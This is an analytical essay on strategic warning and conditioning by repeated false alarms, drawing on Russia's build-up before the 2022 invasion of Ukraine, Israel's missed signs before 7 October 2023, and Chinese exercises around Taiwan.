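Russia's readiness test near Ukraine began in March 2021. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) cites Ukrainian sources that put the force at up to 80,000. On 22 April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declared the manoeuvres over. He also told troops to leave their weapons in western Russia for another exercise later in the year (Isachenkov, 2021, *Russia orders troop pullback, but keeps weapons near Ukraine*). The next day an American defence official called the announcement "insufficient to give us comfort", according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

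OSW, a Warsaw research institute, calculated in *Troops withdrawing?* (2021) that only about 10 per cent of the force had left the border area. Most of the rest had permanent bases there, and OSW put the total still facing Ukraine at about 150,000. Estimates of the build-up differ partly because some apparently include these garrisons and others do not. Soldiers of the 41st Army returned to Siberia by train but left their vehicles at Pogonovo, a training ground near Voronezh. These soldiers numbered at most 4,000, but OSW pointed out that Russia could now send them back to Pogonovo without attracting much notice.

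US officials relaxed, much as they had in August 1968. President Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva in June 2021, and the White House believed the crisis was over, according to *Out of the Shadows*, Frank Leith Jones's 2026 study for the US Army War College. Jones relies heavily on what Western officials later told journalists, and those officials had reason to stress their own foresight.

In September Russia held Zapad 2021 with Belarus. Moscow put participation at up to 200,000, which Gustafson and colleagues consider grossly inflated. Some of the equipment from Pogonovo took part, and all of it was then supposed to return to Siberia. In late October the defence analysts at Janes (2021) reported that it had probably gone to Yelnya, in western Russia, instead. British officials noticed that prominent units sent to Belarus for Zapad had also stayed there, with large stocks of ammunition. Shoigu's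 explanation for leaving the weapons behind no longer applied once Zapad ended, so their continued presence was more suspicious than it had been in the summer.

| Period | Russia's explanation | Estimated force |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | Readiness test, in answer to NATO | Up to 80,000 (Ukrainian sources) |
| September 2021 | Zapad 2021 exercise | Up to 200,000 (Russia's inflated figure) |
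| December 2021 | Defence against NATO's expansion | 70,000, possibly rising to 175,000 (US officials) |
| February 2022 | Exercises, with some units returning to base | 150,000 or more (Estonian intelligence) |

### Plans first, blood later

In the spring of 2021, American and British analysts could see the troops but had little idea what Moscow intended. This changed in the summer. The BBC's *Ukraine*, a report based on intelligence officials' accounts, quotes one official who recalls seeing "a small group of senior people planning for a full military invasion". Officials have not disclosed exactly how they learned this.

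Zapad also caught the attention of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, whose director called it a "pretty significant tell". According to Jones, analysts there noticed that it was larger than the 2020 exercise. That is a weak comparison, because Russia rotates its main autumn exercise among its military districts and had held the 2020 one in the south. They also reported a different mix of forces, which may have been more informative.

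In mid-October Biden's advisers briefed him on a Russian plan to attack on several fronts in winter, seize Kyiv within days and replace the government of President Volodymyr Zelensky. Their briefing drew on intercepted communications, human sources and satellite pictures. Russia was also stockpiling munitions and food near its troops. The evidence in April had pointed to intimidation, and some officials still favoured that explanation, but most of the new evidence pointed to an invasion. The spring build-up probably helped analysts by giving them something to compare the new one with.

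On 28 January 2022 the United States revealed that Russia was setting up field hospitals and bringing in blood, which an exercise rarely needs. Analysts also saw new roads and temporary buildings near the border. These signs came more than three months after the October briefing and confirmed a judgment that analysts had based mainly on the plans. A government that distrusted the plans and waited for news of the blood supplies would have had less than four weeks to prepare for the invasion.

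Some of the evidence still puzzled American analysts. Moscow had not given its war plans to the field commanders who would carry them out, and troops arriving near the border did not know they were probably going to war. Egypt had also kept most of its army uninformed in 1973. Someone listening only to Russian field units would have heard little about an invasion. The Americans knew more because, by their own account, they had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership.

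In late 2021 American officials disagreed about whether Putin had made a final decision to attack Ukraine. The CIA's director, William Burns, returned from Moscow in early November believing that Putin had. In December the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, still said that he had not. American officials told Ukraine and their allies that an attack was likely without waiting to settle the question. Before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, CIA analysts had reported that the Soviet army was ready but had left Soviet intentions open.

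### Doubts in Paris and Berlin

At the end of October Biden shared some of the intelligence with the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and only the British prime minister found an invasion plausible. In mid-November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's 30 ambassadors. French and German officials saw no good reason for Russia to invade and said its force was too small to occupy Ukraine. Others thought Russia was holding exercises, as it claimed, or trying to frighten people. Some feared a strong response would provoke an attack. The doubters also pointed out that even Ukraine was sceptical.

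American officials would not share all their raw evidence, for fear of exposing their sources, so their allies had to take much of the case on trust. That was difficult because the United States and Britain had publicly justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq with incorrect intelligence about weapons. The memory of Iraq also affected London, where some officials met the intelligence with near-disbelief until late 2021, when the Joint Intelligence Committee formally judged an invasion "highly likely". The committee had a strict procedure, which was a response to Iraq.

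There is little direct evidence that the spring build-up encouraged the ambassadors who expected an exercise or a threat, though it could have. French military intelligence had followed the Russian forces closely since Zapad, according to the general who took over the service after the invasion, so its analysts were still paying attention. They thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost", in the words of France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, and that Russia had other options. They also expected any attack to wait for better weather. Intelligence from allies changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion. France's head of military intelligence lost his post in March, reportedly because of inadequate briefings on the threat.

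Gustafson and colleagues attribute the French mistake to mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that an opponent weighs costs as they would. The French were right that an invasion would be costly, and by August 2023 American officials were privately putting Russian casualties at about 300,000. But Putin seems to have expected Ukrainians not to fight, as in 2014, and some of his soldiers packed dress uniforms for a parade. Whether the force could occupy Ukraine was therefore a poor guide to whether he would send it.

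Senior American officers wrongly expected Kyiv to fall, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's director later admitted misjudging Ukraine's will to resist. This error may have helped the Americans predict the invasion, because an attack is easier to believe in when it seems likely to succeed.

Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had not decided to, and that thousands of scenarios were still possible. Immediately before the invasion, he reportedly told Burns that it would not happen. He was in Kyiv for talks when it began, and according to *Der Spiegel*'s sources, a hastily arranged special forces mission had to get him out.

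After a month of further briefings, the sceptical allies agreed to plan for an invasion, though they still did not accept that one was coming. Planning required much less certainty than mobilizing, so the alliance could start work on sanctions and reinforcements before the United States had convinced them that Putin intended to invade.

### Kyiv's reasons

The spring build-up probably had more influence in Ukraine. In November the defence ministry described the new build-up as part of a continuing pattern of moving troops to keep the region tense and put political pressure on neighbours. The ministry had learned to expect pressure and interpreted the new force that way, as Western observers did in 1968 when they took Soviet troop movements for bargaining.

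Eight years of war in the east had also shaped Ukrainian ideas about where Russia would attack. Commanders expected the main effort in the Donbas, part of which Russian-backed forces already held. They thought the ground north of Kyiv was unsuitable for an offensive and took the Russian troops there for a diversion. On 12 January Burns told Zelensky that Russia meant to seize Hostomel airport, just outside the capital, and fly in troops. Russia still achieved tactical surprise there six weeks later, and early in the invasion it outnumbered the defenders in the north by 12 to 1.

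Zelensky also had economic reasons for caution. When Blinken, the US secretary of state, warned him privately in Glasgow on 2 November, he found the information too vague to justify alarming the markets. He thought that if the danger were urgent, the United States should already have sent better weapons. In January he asked Biden to "calm down the messaging". The war scare cost Ukraine more than $15 billion, according to estimates. Zelensky also worried that mobilizing would let Putin accuse Ukraine of provoking a fight. After the invasion he said that panic would have caused people to flee and made the country easier to conquer.

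A leader could have these reasons for a high alert threshold and still think an invasion quite likely, but Zelensky seems also to have thought it unlikely. In late January he called the build-up psychological pressure, and an adviser said Zelensky had believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. His explanation that he wanted to avoid panic is more flattering than disbelief, though he was already giving it in November, before he had anything to excuse.

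Other Ukrainians drew a different conclusion from the same build-ups. On 20 November Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, publicly predicted an attack in January or February and said that Russia had used the Zapad exercise as cover. The armed forces' commander, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilize faster, but political leaders held him back. Budanov's service had worked closely with the CIA for years, so it had more reason than the ambassadors in Brussels to trust American intelligence.

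### Publishing the plans

Several of Biden's advisers had served in the White House in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea with unmarked soldiers and denied that they were Russian. They wanted to expose the next cover story before Moscow could use it. In the autumn of 2021 Biden told the intelligence agencies to start declassifying material.

On 3 December 2021, US officials gave The Washington Post a declassified document and a map with satellite pictures, the first of several disclosures about Russia's plans. According to the document and map, Russia might use 100 battalion tactical groups, which are mixed units of infantry, tanks and artillery, with about 175,000 troops in all. Fifty of the groups were already in place. In January the Pentagon said that Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine and blame it on Kyiv. In February the State Department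 described a Russian plan to make a fake video with corpses and actors playing mourners. Britain also released details of Russian plans to install a puppet government in Kyiv.

The troop counts and field hospitals undermined Russia's claim that its forces were only exercising or defending the country. The advance warnings about staged attacks were meant to make people less likely to believe a later claim that Ukraine had started the war. The commercial satellite pictures were especially useful because anyone could check them, which made it easier to believe the evidence that outsiders could not check, such as the intercepted plans.

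Russia invaded anyway and used some of its pretexts, including a car bombing in the Donbas that it blamed on Ukraine. American and British officials told the BBC that publishing the intelligence had still prevented Russia from presenting the war as self-defence, and had made the Western response faster and more united. They were judging their own work, and the response to a full-scale invasion might have been strong without it.

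### The dates that passed

Western officials also gave dates for an invasion. According to Gustafson and colleagues, they thought one likely on 20 January, Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February, and other sources expected it before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. All three dates passed without an invasion. In January, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had dismissed the warnings as "hysteria" (Michigan Public, 2022).

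Moscow made the predicted February invasion dates look even less credible by announcing on 15 February that some of its units were returning to base. The next day NATO's secretary-general said he saw no de-escalation, and American officials told reporters that Russia had added perhaps 7,000 troops. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced Putin had decided to invade.

Russian and Belarusian troops had begun a joint exercise in Belarus on 10 February. It was due to end on the 20th, and Belarus's foreign minister had promised that every Russian soldier would then leave. On the 20th the Belarusian defence minister announced that the two armies would continue checking their readiness, citing the tension in the Donbas. As with Šumava, the extension could have been only a threat, but Russian forces were within reach of Kyiv, and Moscow had ignored Ukraine's formal questions about its troops.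 Putin recognized the two separatist regions of the Donbas as independent on the 21st. Russia invaded at four in the morning on 24 February, sending some of its forces from Belarus.

The missed dates probably harmed the warnings' credibility somewhat. Kahl remarked in 2023 that the Americans and British had got the timing wrong before they got it right, and officials remember people asking why they were being so hysterical. But French, German and Ukrainian leaders had expressed doubts by November, before the first of these dates, so the missed dates cannot have caused those doubts, though they may have made it easier to go on doubting.

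Three forecast dates that passed without an attack were also too few to justify much disbelief. Under the 1/(*n*+2) rule, the chance of attack on the next date would still have been 1 in 5. The Russian force was growing in plain view, whereas the Dutch government had been left to wonder whether Germany had abandoned its plans. American officials also kept repeating their forecast, unlike the analysts who dropped theirs about Laos in 1969.

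Some of the invasion dates that officials gave may have been right at the time. American intelligence later indicated that Putin had ordered the invasion for about 22 February, and Blinken believes that publicity delayed it. If he is right, the earlier warnings delayed the attack without preventing it, which helped make the predicted dates wrong. Blinken has an interest in believing this, and only Russian records could settle the question.

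A bigger risk to the credibility of published intelligence may come from what governments did after their accurate warnings of 2022. Gustafson and colleagues report that later releases rested on medium- or low-confidence assessments. One official explained that speaking before Putin acted mattered more than having solid intelligence. Gustafson and colleagues think this could waste the trust those warnings had earned.

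## Hamas drills and the alarms before 7 October 2023

Israel had obtained an attack plan drawn up by Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that had ruled the Gaza Strip since 2007, but senior Israeli officers thought Hamas could not carry it out. On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers led by Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli observers had watched Hamas rehearse much of the attack. The night before, officers explained new warning signs by pointing to earlier ones that had come to nothing. Repetition influenced their decisions more directly than in most earlier cases, though Hamas probably did not plan the false alarms that mattered most.

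### Rehearsals on video

From December 2020 Hamas and other armed groups in Gaza held a joint exercise called Strong Pillar. According to the BBC's *How Hamas built a force to attack Israel on 7 October*, they held it four times, practised taking hostages and breaching Israel's defences, and posted the drills on social media. One training site was less than a kilometre from the barrier around Gaza. In the last video, posted on 12 September 2023, fighters blow up a replica of the border gate, drive through in pickup trucks and clear a full-scale model of an Israeli town, according to an Associated Press report in the Brooklyn Eagle, *Hamas practiced in plain sight, posting video of mock attack* (2023).

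Hamas had previously held the exercise in December, but the 2023 exercise came nearly four months early, to coincide with the anniversary of Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza (Los Angeles Times, 2023). An analyst could have noticed the change, but the anniversary offered a harmless reason for it.

Smaller drills were much more frequent. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, collects press reports about them. In July 2023 several battalions of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, were training twice a week to seize Israeli villages. In late September the Israeli army's Gaza Division heard that six battalions were holding weekly drills, but the division's intelligence officer stressed how much Hamas gained from a calm border.

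Hamas also organized riots at the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, an account of the army's inquiry into that night. In September people tried to breach the fence, and late that month an explosive balloon started a fire in the village of Kfar Aza. The army struck Hamas posts in response. Some mid-ranking analysts thought the riots showed that Hamas was willing to escalate. The senior intelligence officer at Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza border, told them, "It's not going to happen."

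At least one alarm may have been more accurate than it seemed. Hanauer and Connell cite a Haaretz report that the army had braced for an attack on Yom Kippur, 25 September. According to Israel365 News, the army's inquiry later found that Hamas had considered attacking that day. If both reports are right, Yom Kippur was like one of Oster's dates, a day the attacker had considered and passed over.

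### The plan called Jericho Wall

Israeli officers called the captured plan "Jericho Wall". The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, obtained versions of it in 2018 and 2022, according to Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), which summarizes the service's inquiry. The later version, about 40 pages long, called for an attack on a sabbath or a Jewish holiday, with drones disabling cameras and communications before fighters stormed villages and bases. The real attack followed the plan closely and took place on a Saturday that was also a holiday.

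The heads of Israeli military intelligence and Southern Command were briefed on Hamas's attack plan in May 2022, and in July the Gaza Division's intelligence officer told senior commanders that such an invasion was the gravest threat the army faced in defending the country. But officials dismissed the plan as aspirational and too difficult for Hamas, according to Bergman and Goldman's *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago*. Planners expected an invasion at up to eight points on the border, according to the German broadcaster DW, while Hamas had more than 60 routes. Nobody ordered analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was preparing to carry out the plan, although they could have used the plan itself as a list of what to look for.

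In July 2023, a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, wrote that the drills of Hamas's Nukhba force were "preparation for the real thing". A senior officer called the analyst's scenario imaginary and wanted to separate what Hamas did for "posing" from what was realistic. In late September or early October, the analyst, known publicly as Sergeant V, wrote again that the training showed Jericho Wall, a captured Hamas attack plan, was no longer only a plan on paper. The officers who dismissed these warnings knew about the same drills but took them as a show, while Sergeant V compared them with the captured plan and concluded that they were rehearsals.

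The sentries who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women doing their military service, were worried too. They reported people approaching the fence with maps, examining the ground and digging holes, at first once or twice a week, then daily, then almost constantly. Superiors told them that the people were farmers, and a senior commander threatened one sentry with a court martial for talking "nonsense". The sentries saw the most activity, so they should have been the least concerned if exposure alone had dulled the observers. Instead, they noticed that the activity was increasing. People recall their own warnings more clearly after a disaster, but Sergeant V's emails date from before the attack.

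After 1973, the Israeli army created a unit to argue against accepted views. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. Its head wrote to senior officials on 21 and 26 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. Michael Milshtein, a former head of the Palestinian department in military intelligence, told Politico that the sentries' reports did not fit the accepted view that Hamas had become more moderate.

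The army is still examining how it handled the plan. Major General Roni Numa, who leads the investigation, said in July 2026 that Israel had failed to understand plans "placed at our doorstep" for nearly a decade, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

### The night of 6–7 October

The army published a summary of its inquiries on 27 February 2025, and the Shin Bet followed a few days later. Each investigated itself, and the army rejected the first version of its Operations Division's inquiry and had to redo it. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that critics fear evidence is disappearing while Israel waits for a state commission of inquiry. The government had not created one by the attack's third anniversary.

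The inquiries agree on the main events. Around nine in the evening on 6 October, the army learned that phones in Gaza were activating Israeli SIM cards, which would let fighters communicate inside Israel. The phones activated 45 cards in stages between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Israeli intelligence also noticed unusual movements among Hamas's rocket units and suspicious activity by senior officials. According to newly released findings described in *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026), Hamas also moved its anti-tank forces, and its military commander, Mohammed Deif, entered an underground emergency shelter.

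The Jerusalem Post's *Timeline probes October 6, hours leading up to October 7 massacre* reports that until half past eleven, intelligence officials reassured commanders that SIM activations had happened many times before. At midnight Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, and his intelligence chief considered whether the activity meant a minor attack, a drill, or a raid by at most a few dozen fighters. They planned a fuller discussion for ten in the morning, then moved it to three.

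At 3:03 the Shin Bet warned other agencies that the signs "could point to Hamas offensive activity". According to Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, wrote on a sheet of paper, "Do not think this is nothing." Finkelman told him by phone that everyone thought an attack in the coming hours was extremely unlikely. Halevi approved another drone and asked for forces at a beach and a tunnel, but neither force went. The Gaza Division's commander expected at worst a bomb on the fence or an anti-tank missile, so he ordered his brigades to stay away from the fence that morning.

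The signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert. The division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and 157 of them died in the fighting that day.

### What the earlier activations were worth

The earlier SIM activations are the best evidence of a cry-wolf effect. JNS's *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm* mentions one at Passover in 2022, which both the Shin Bet and the army took for a drill. The Shin Bet says that the number of cards activated in October 2023 was similar to the number activated at the same time of year in 2022. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports, however, that far more cards came on in October 2023, over a wider area. If so, officers treated a larger event as a repeat of smaller ones. The Shin Bet had the data, but it also had reason to make the earlier activations look similar.

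Even if the signs closely matched earlier drills, doing so little was not justified. Waking several hundred soldiers before dawn is a small burden, and even a 1 in 100 chance of a raid would have justified it. Lieutenant Colonel Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, later said that with one hour's warning the battalion could have blocked the roads and had every fighter equipped and outside.

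Other signs appeared along with the SIM cards, and officials had two harmless explanations for them. Hamas might be holding a drill, or it might fear an Israeli strike, because leaks from a recent cabinet meeting suggested that Israel was considering killing Hamas's leaders. A drill would explain the SIM cards but not so easily why Deif went into an emergency shelter. Fear of a strike would explain the shelter and perhaps the rocket and anti-tank units, but fighters defending Gaza have little use for phones that work in Israel. Officials could keep both explanations because they judged each sign separately, and many of them saw only some of the signs. The army's inquiry concluded that someone with the full picture would probably have raised an alert.

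Officers also worried about what an alert would reveal. According to Ilnai, the Shin Bet had spent years planting the SIM cards in Gaza, and a visible alert could have shown Hamas that Israel was tracking them. Halevi told his officers to stay awake but not to make a "festival" of it. The head of the Operations Division asked the air force to avoid anything conspicuous, partly to protect the source and partly so that Hamas would not think Israel was about to attack. A senior air force officer went back to sleep and slept until the sirens sounded. In 1973, Zeira had kept his listening devices switched off out of a similar fear of exposure.

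Concern for the source could have kept the army from raising an alert even if no SIM cards had been activated before. It made officers demand stronger evidence of an attack, while the earlier activations made the danger seem smaller. The two effects are hard to separate, because an officer who expects a drill will see no reason to risk a valuable source. Ilnai also quotes a former senior officer who thinks Halevi mainly wanted to control everyone's actions and used secrecy to do so. The army's inquiry found that units could have prepared without exposing the source.

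There is also some evidence of inattention. The Gaza Division's commander never entered the intelligence operations room that night, according to one of Ilnai's sources. Friday 6 October had been so quiet that an intelligence officer had nothing to put in the daily report, and some commanders had brought their children to the base. But senior officers spent much of the night discussing the signs, so a low estimate of the threat explains their decisions better than inattention does.

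### Calm, the fence and the West Bank

The officers' low estimate also came from a belief among Israeli leaders that Hamas wanted calm. Israel let Qatar send money to Gaza and let some Gazans work in Israel, and thought this gave Hamas something to lose. In June 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Hamas was deterred from a major attack. Ten days before the attack, he, the defence minister and the security chiefs agreed that Hamas did not want escalation. Officers who held this belief had a reason to dismiss even the first drill. The belief had a similar effect to the Concept in 1973, and repeated harmless drills made it easier to keep.

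The barrier also encouraged confidence. It was up to six metres high and had cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, which replaced manned posts. The Shin Bet later found that Israel had overestimated the barrier. Hamas quickly disabled the sensors. Even if they had worked, they would have given only a few minutes' notice, enough for little more than a tactical warning.

Trust in technology and competing priorities also led Israel to collect less intelligence. From 2021 Unit 8200 reduced its coverage of Gaza, paused it at night and at weekends, and stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios. Numa was shocked to learn that some people thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners. These cuts made the reassuring reports less reliable, because analysts who heard no preparations could not tell whether Hamas was making none or Israel had missed them.

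Israel's attention had also moved to the West Bank, where the government wanted to protect settlers. The army reportedly moved two commando companies there from the Gaza border days before the attack. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' political priorities strengthened the accepted view of Hamas and could override warnings that contradicted it. These priorities explain the thin garrison better than repeated alarms do, but they do not explain why the soldiers who were there received no alert.

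### Whether Hamas meant to dull its watchers

Hamas deceived Israel about its intentions, but it is less clear that the drills were part of the deception. Hanauer and Connell, drawing on The Washington Post, report that Hamas gave Israel intelligence on a rival group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in May 2023 to look like a possible partner. They also report that Hamas encouraged the border protests so that a crowd of attackers would later seem routine. That would be deliberate conditioning, but it fits the attack poorly, because Hamas kept the border quiet on the Friday before the attack and struck at dawn the next morning with no protest to hide behind. Instead, the sudden calm reassured commanders by giving them a rest after weeks of trouble.

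Hamas had ordinary reasons for the drills it published. Fighters needed to practise, and Ismail Haniyeh, Hamas's leader, called the first Strong Pillar exercise "a strong message and a sign of unity" among the armed groups. Hamas may have noticed that Israel did not react and taken advantage of it, but observers can only infer this from the result. In the Los Angeles Times report, the defence analyst Bradley Bowman saw signs that Hamas had deliberately directed Israel's attention to the West Bank. The model town in the September video carried the name of a settlement there, though the name may also have been propaganda for a Palestinian audience.

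Two days after the attack, The Irish Times (2023) presented Hamas's behaviour as deception, drawing partly on a source close to the group. Hamas had good reason to boast by then, so orders or minutes from before the attack would be much better evidence that it meant to wear down Israel's responses.

By contrast, the earlier SIM card activations were probably a by-product of Hamas's training, not an attempt to mislead Israel. They reassured Israeli officers on the last night, but Hamas apparently did not know that Israel was tracking the cards. If it had known, it would hardly have relied on them for its most secret operation.

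## Chinese exercises around Taiwan

China claims self-governing Taiwan as its territory and has never renounced the use of force to take it. Since August 2022 it has held six large exercises around the island, and its military aircraft fly nearby on most days. No attack has followed. Historians could look back for deception in the manoeuvres before Suez or Gaza because they knew those had ended in war. The outcome around Taiwan is still unknown, and there may be no deception.

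### Flights since 2020

An air defence identification zone (ADIZ) is an area, wider than a country's own airspace, in which its military monitors approaching aircraft. On paper, Taiwan's zone covers part of mainland China, but according to TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?*, Taiwan enforces it only east and south of the median line, an informal line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait that both sides used to respect.

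| Year | Chinese military flights into the zone | All Chinese military flights near Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 380 | – |
| 2021 | 972 | – |
| 2022 | 1,737 | – |
| 2023 | about 1,700 | 4,734 |
| 2024 | about 3,075 | 5,107 |
| 2025 | 3,764 | 5,709 |
| 2026, to November | about 1,800 | 2,558 |

All these figures derive from Taiwan's defence ministry, but different groups compiled them. The counts for 2021 and 2022 come from *2022 in ADIZ Violations*, published by CSIS, an American research institute. Its later review, *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), gives the 2025 figures and enough averages to work out those for 2023 and 2024. Taiwan's ruling party supplied the 2020 figure and the yearly totals of all flights. *Chinese military aircraft incursions near Taiwan increased 15-fold in last five years*, a report by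 the Indian news agency IANS, shows the party's series rising from 380 in 2020 to 5,709 in 2025. That series seems to compare flights into the zone in 2020 with all flights in 2025. Flights into the zone alone increased about tenfold.

Crossings of the median line have grown even faster. In October 2020 Taiwan's defence minister reported 49 so far that year, the most since 1990 (Focus Taiwan, *Chinese warplanes make most median line crossings in 30 years (update)*, 2020). The Taiwan Security Monitor at George Mason University reported 137 in November 2026 alone (Connell, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, 2026).

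Yet *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) found that every month of 2026 up to October had fewer flights than the same month of 2025, and November was 27 per cent below the year before. The 202 flights into the zone that November were still more than six times the monthly average of 2020. Because the baseline has shifted, an observer who compares November only with last year will see a decline and may take a high level of activity for a low one.

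Ho and Morris (2026), of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, compared Chinese activity around Taiwan in the first 231 days of 2025 and 2026. Flights fell by 51 per cent and naval ships by 5 per cent, while sightings of coast guard and other government ships rose from 183 to 457. Since June, Chinese coast guard formations have relieved one another in the waters east of Taiwan, where they had not patrolled before. Beijing calls these "normalized law-enforcement patrols".

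### The large exercises

Governments worry most about the six large exercises, which sent aircraft and ships to several sides of the island at once. Tang (2026), in *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, used Taiwanese reports to compile figures on the forces in the last five. The ship totals are sums of daily counts, so a ship that stayed for two days counts twice.

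| Exercise | Date | Days | Notice | Flights | Naval ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | August 2022 | 7 | Two days | Nearly 450 into the zone that month | – |
| Joint Sword | April 2023 | 3 | Same day | 232 | 32 |
| Joint Sword-2024A | May 2024 | 2 | Same day | 111 | 46 |
| Joint Sword-2024B | October 2024 | 1 | Same day | 153 | 14 |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | April 2025 | 2 | Same day | 135 | 38 |
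| Justice Mission 2025 | December 2025 | 3 | Same day | 210 | 48 |

China held the first exercise after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. It fired ballistic missiles over the island and continued the exercise for three days after the announced end.

Since then, China has given less notice of its exercises, though the forces involved have not grown steadily. China's state news agency announced Justice Mission at 7:31 on the morning it began, though the live-fire closure zones took effect only the next day. Those zones covered a larger area than those of any earlier exercise, and several reached into Taiwan's territorial waters. Tang points out that China had used all the locations before. China announced no named exercise in the first eleven months of 2026.

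### The "fig leaf"

Admiral Samuel Paparo, who became the American commander for the Indo-Pacific in 2024, has warned repeatedly that China could attack under the "fig leaf" of an exercise. In February 2024, according to Taiwan News, he said that the erosion of strategic, operational and tactical warning "is real". Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* (2025) reported his evidence that the Chinese military's summer exercise grew from one brigade in 2021 to six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, when it also included 150 naval vessels and 200 landing craft.

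These summer landing exercises are separate from the named exercises around Taiwan and matter more for an invasion. Justice Mission included one large amphibious assault ship, which can carry roughly a thousand troops. Forty-two brigades could total well over 100,000 troops, although Paparo did not say they all trained at once.

Taiwan's defence ministry calls the danger "transitioning from exercises to actual war". During Justice Mission, the military admitted under questioning from reporters that China now needs less time to move from routine training to a large exercise, according to Ocon's *Taiwan's Response to "Justice Mission-2025"*. The ministry also said it had seen abnormal movements beforehand and prepared. It had an incentive to say so, but the claim is plausible because the ships were already moving into position when Beijing made its announcement.

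### Fewer scrambles, faster alerts

Taiwan has reduced its response to routine Chinese flights. At first its air force sent fighters to meet every Chinese aircraft, which took about 1,000 flight hours in 2020 (Taipei Times (2021)) and cost almost $900 million by October of that year. It then sent slower aircraft to meet slow ones. In March 2021 a deputy defence minister told parliament that ground-based missile units now did most of the tracking, because Taiwan was "considering the war of attrition issue" (Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan tracking intruding Chinese aircraft with ground missiles* (2021)).

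Repeated Chinese flights led Taiwan's air force to raise its threshold for scrambling fighters, its most expensive response. This is the clearest sign that repetition has weakened Taiwan's response, but the decision was about cost. Missile crews still track the aircraft, which is cheaper and can be repeated indefinitely, and the defense ministry publishes the numbers every day. This approach is close to what Grabo recommended. Its drawback is that a surprise strike during a routine flight would catch more of Taiwan's fighters on the ground.

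Taiwan's response to large exercises has become stronger. In January 2025 it adopted new rules that sort Chinese activity into low, medium and high intensity, each with its own level of readiness. The Ministry of National Defense's *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025) states that units move to tactical positions with live ammunition when China announces drills around the strait or takes unannounced coercive action. In December 2025 the air force scrambled Mirage fighters, moved other aircraft to a base on the east coast and loaded some F-16s with anti-ship missiles.

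The rule makes conditioning harder because no officer has to judge each time whether this exercise is the dangerous one. Israeli commanders had to make that judgment on the night before the Hamas attack and got it wrong. Taiwan can keep to its rule because large exercises are rare, and the six took up only about 18 days in more than three years. If China held one every two weeks, the alerts would cost as much as the scrambles did in 2020, and the ministry would be under the same pressure to cut them.

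Taiwan's military has also changed its training. Its main annual exercise, Han Kuang, ran for ten days in 2025, its longest run yet, and included war games with no fixed outcome. In June 2026 the defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that "the warning time is shortening", as the army practised going straight from peacetime to war. Some drills now begin with a simulated Chinese exercise that suddenly becomes an attack (Reuters' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* (2026)).

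The political evidence is mixed. In December 2022, four months after the first exercise, Taiwan's government announced it would lengthen conscription from four months to a year. President Lai Ching-te wants to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of GDP before 2030. But on the second day of Justice Mission, as Chinese rockets landed in the sea, opposition lawmakers blocked a special defence budget of about $40 billion for the fifth time.

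The opposition justified that vote by saying it wanted President Lai to explain the plan to parliament in person, and the leader of the largest opposition party blamed his policies for provoking Beijing. The vote may therefore not reflect indifference to a familiar threat, since someone can fear an attack and still think that weapons are the wrong answer. In May 2026 parliament approved a first instalment of about $259 million for American weapons.

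Foreign analysts, at least, still pay attention to Chinese military flights near Taiwan. In late February and early March 2026, Taiwan detected no Chinese military aircraft on nine days out of ten, and several analysts found this alarming. Drew Thompson, a researcher in Singapore, wrote that "the lack of a rational explanation is disconcerting" (AFP's *Sharp drop in Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan raises questions* (2026)). Others said that flights drop every year during the annual session of China's parliament. Repetition had made daily flights normal, so a quiet week stood out, which is useful if a lull comes before an attack.

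### What the exercises might be for

The proposed explanations for the exercises are training, political signalling, wearing down Taiwan's forces and preparing cover for an attack. China could have all of these aims at once, so it is more useful to ask which one best predicts what it does next.

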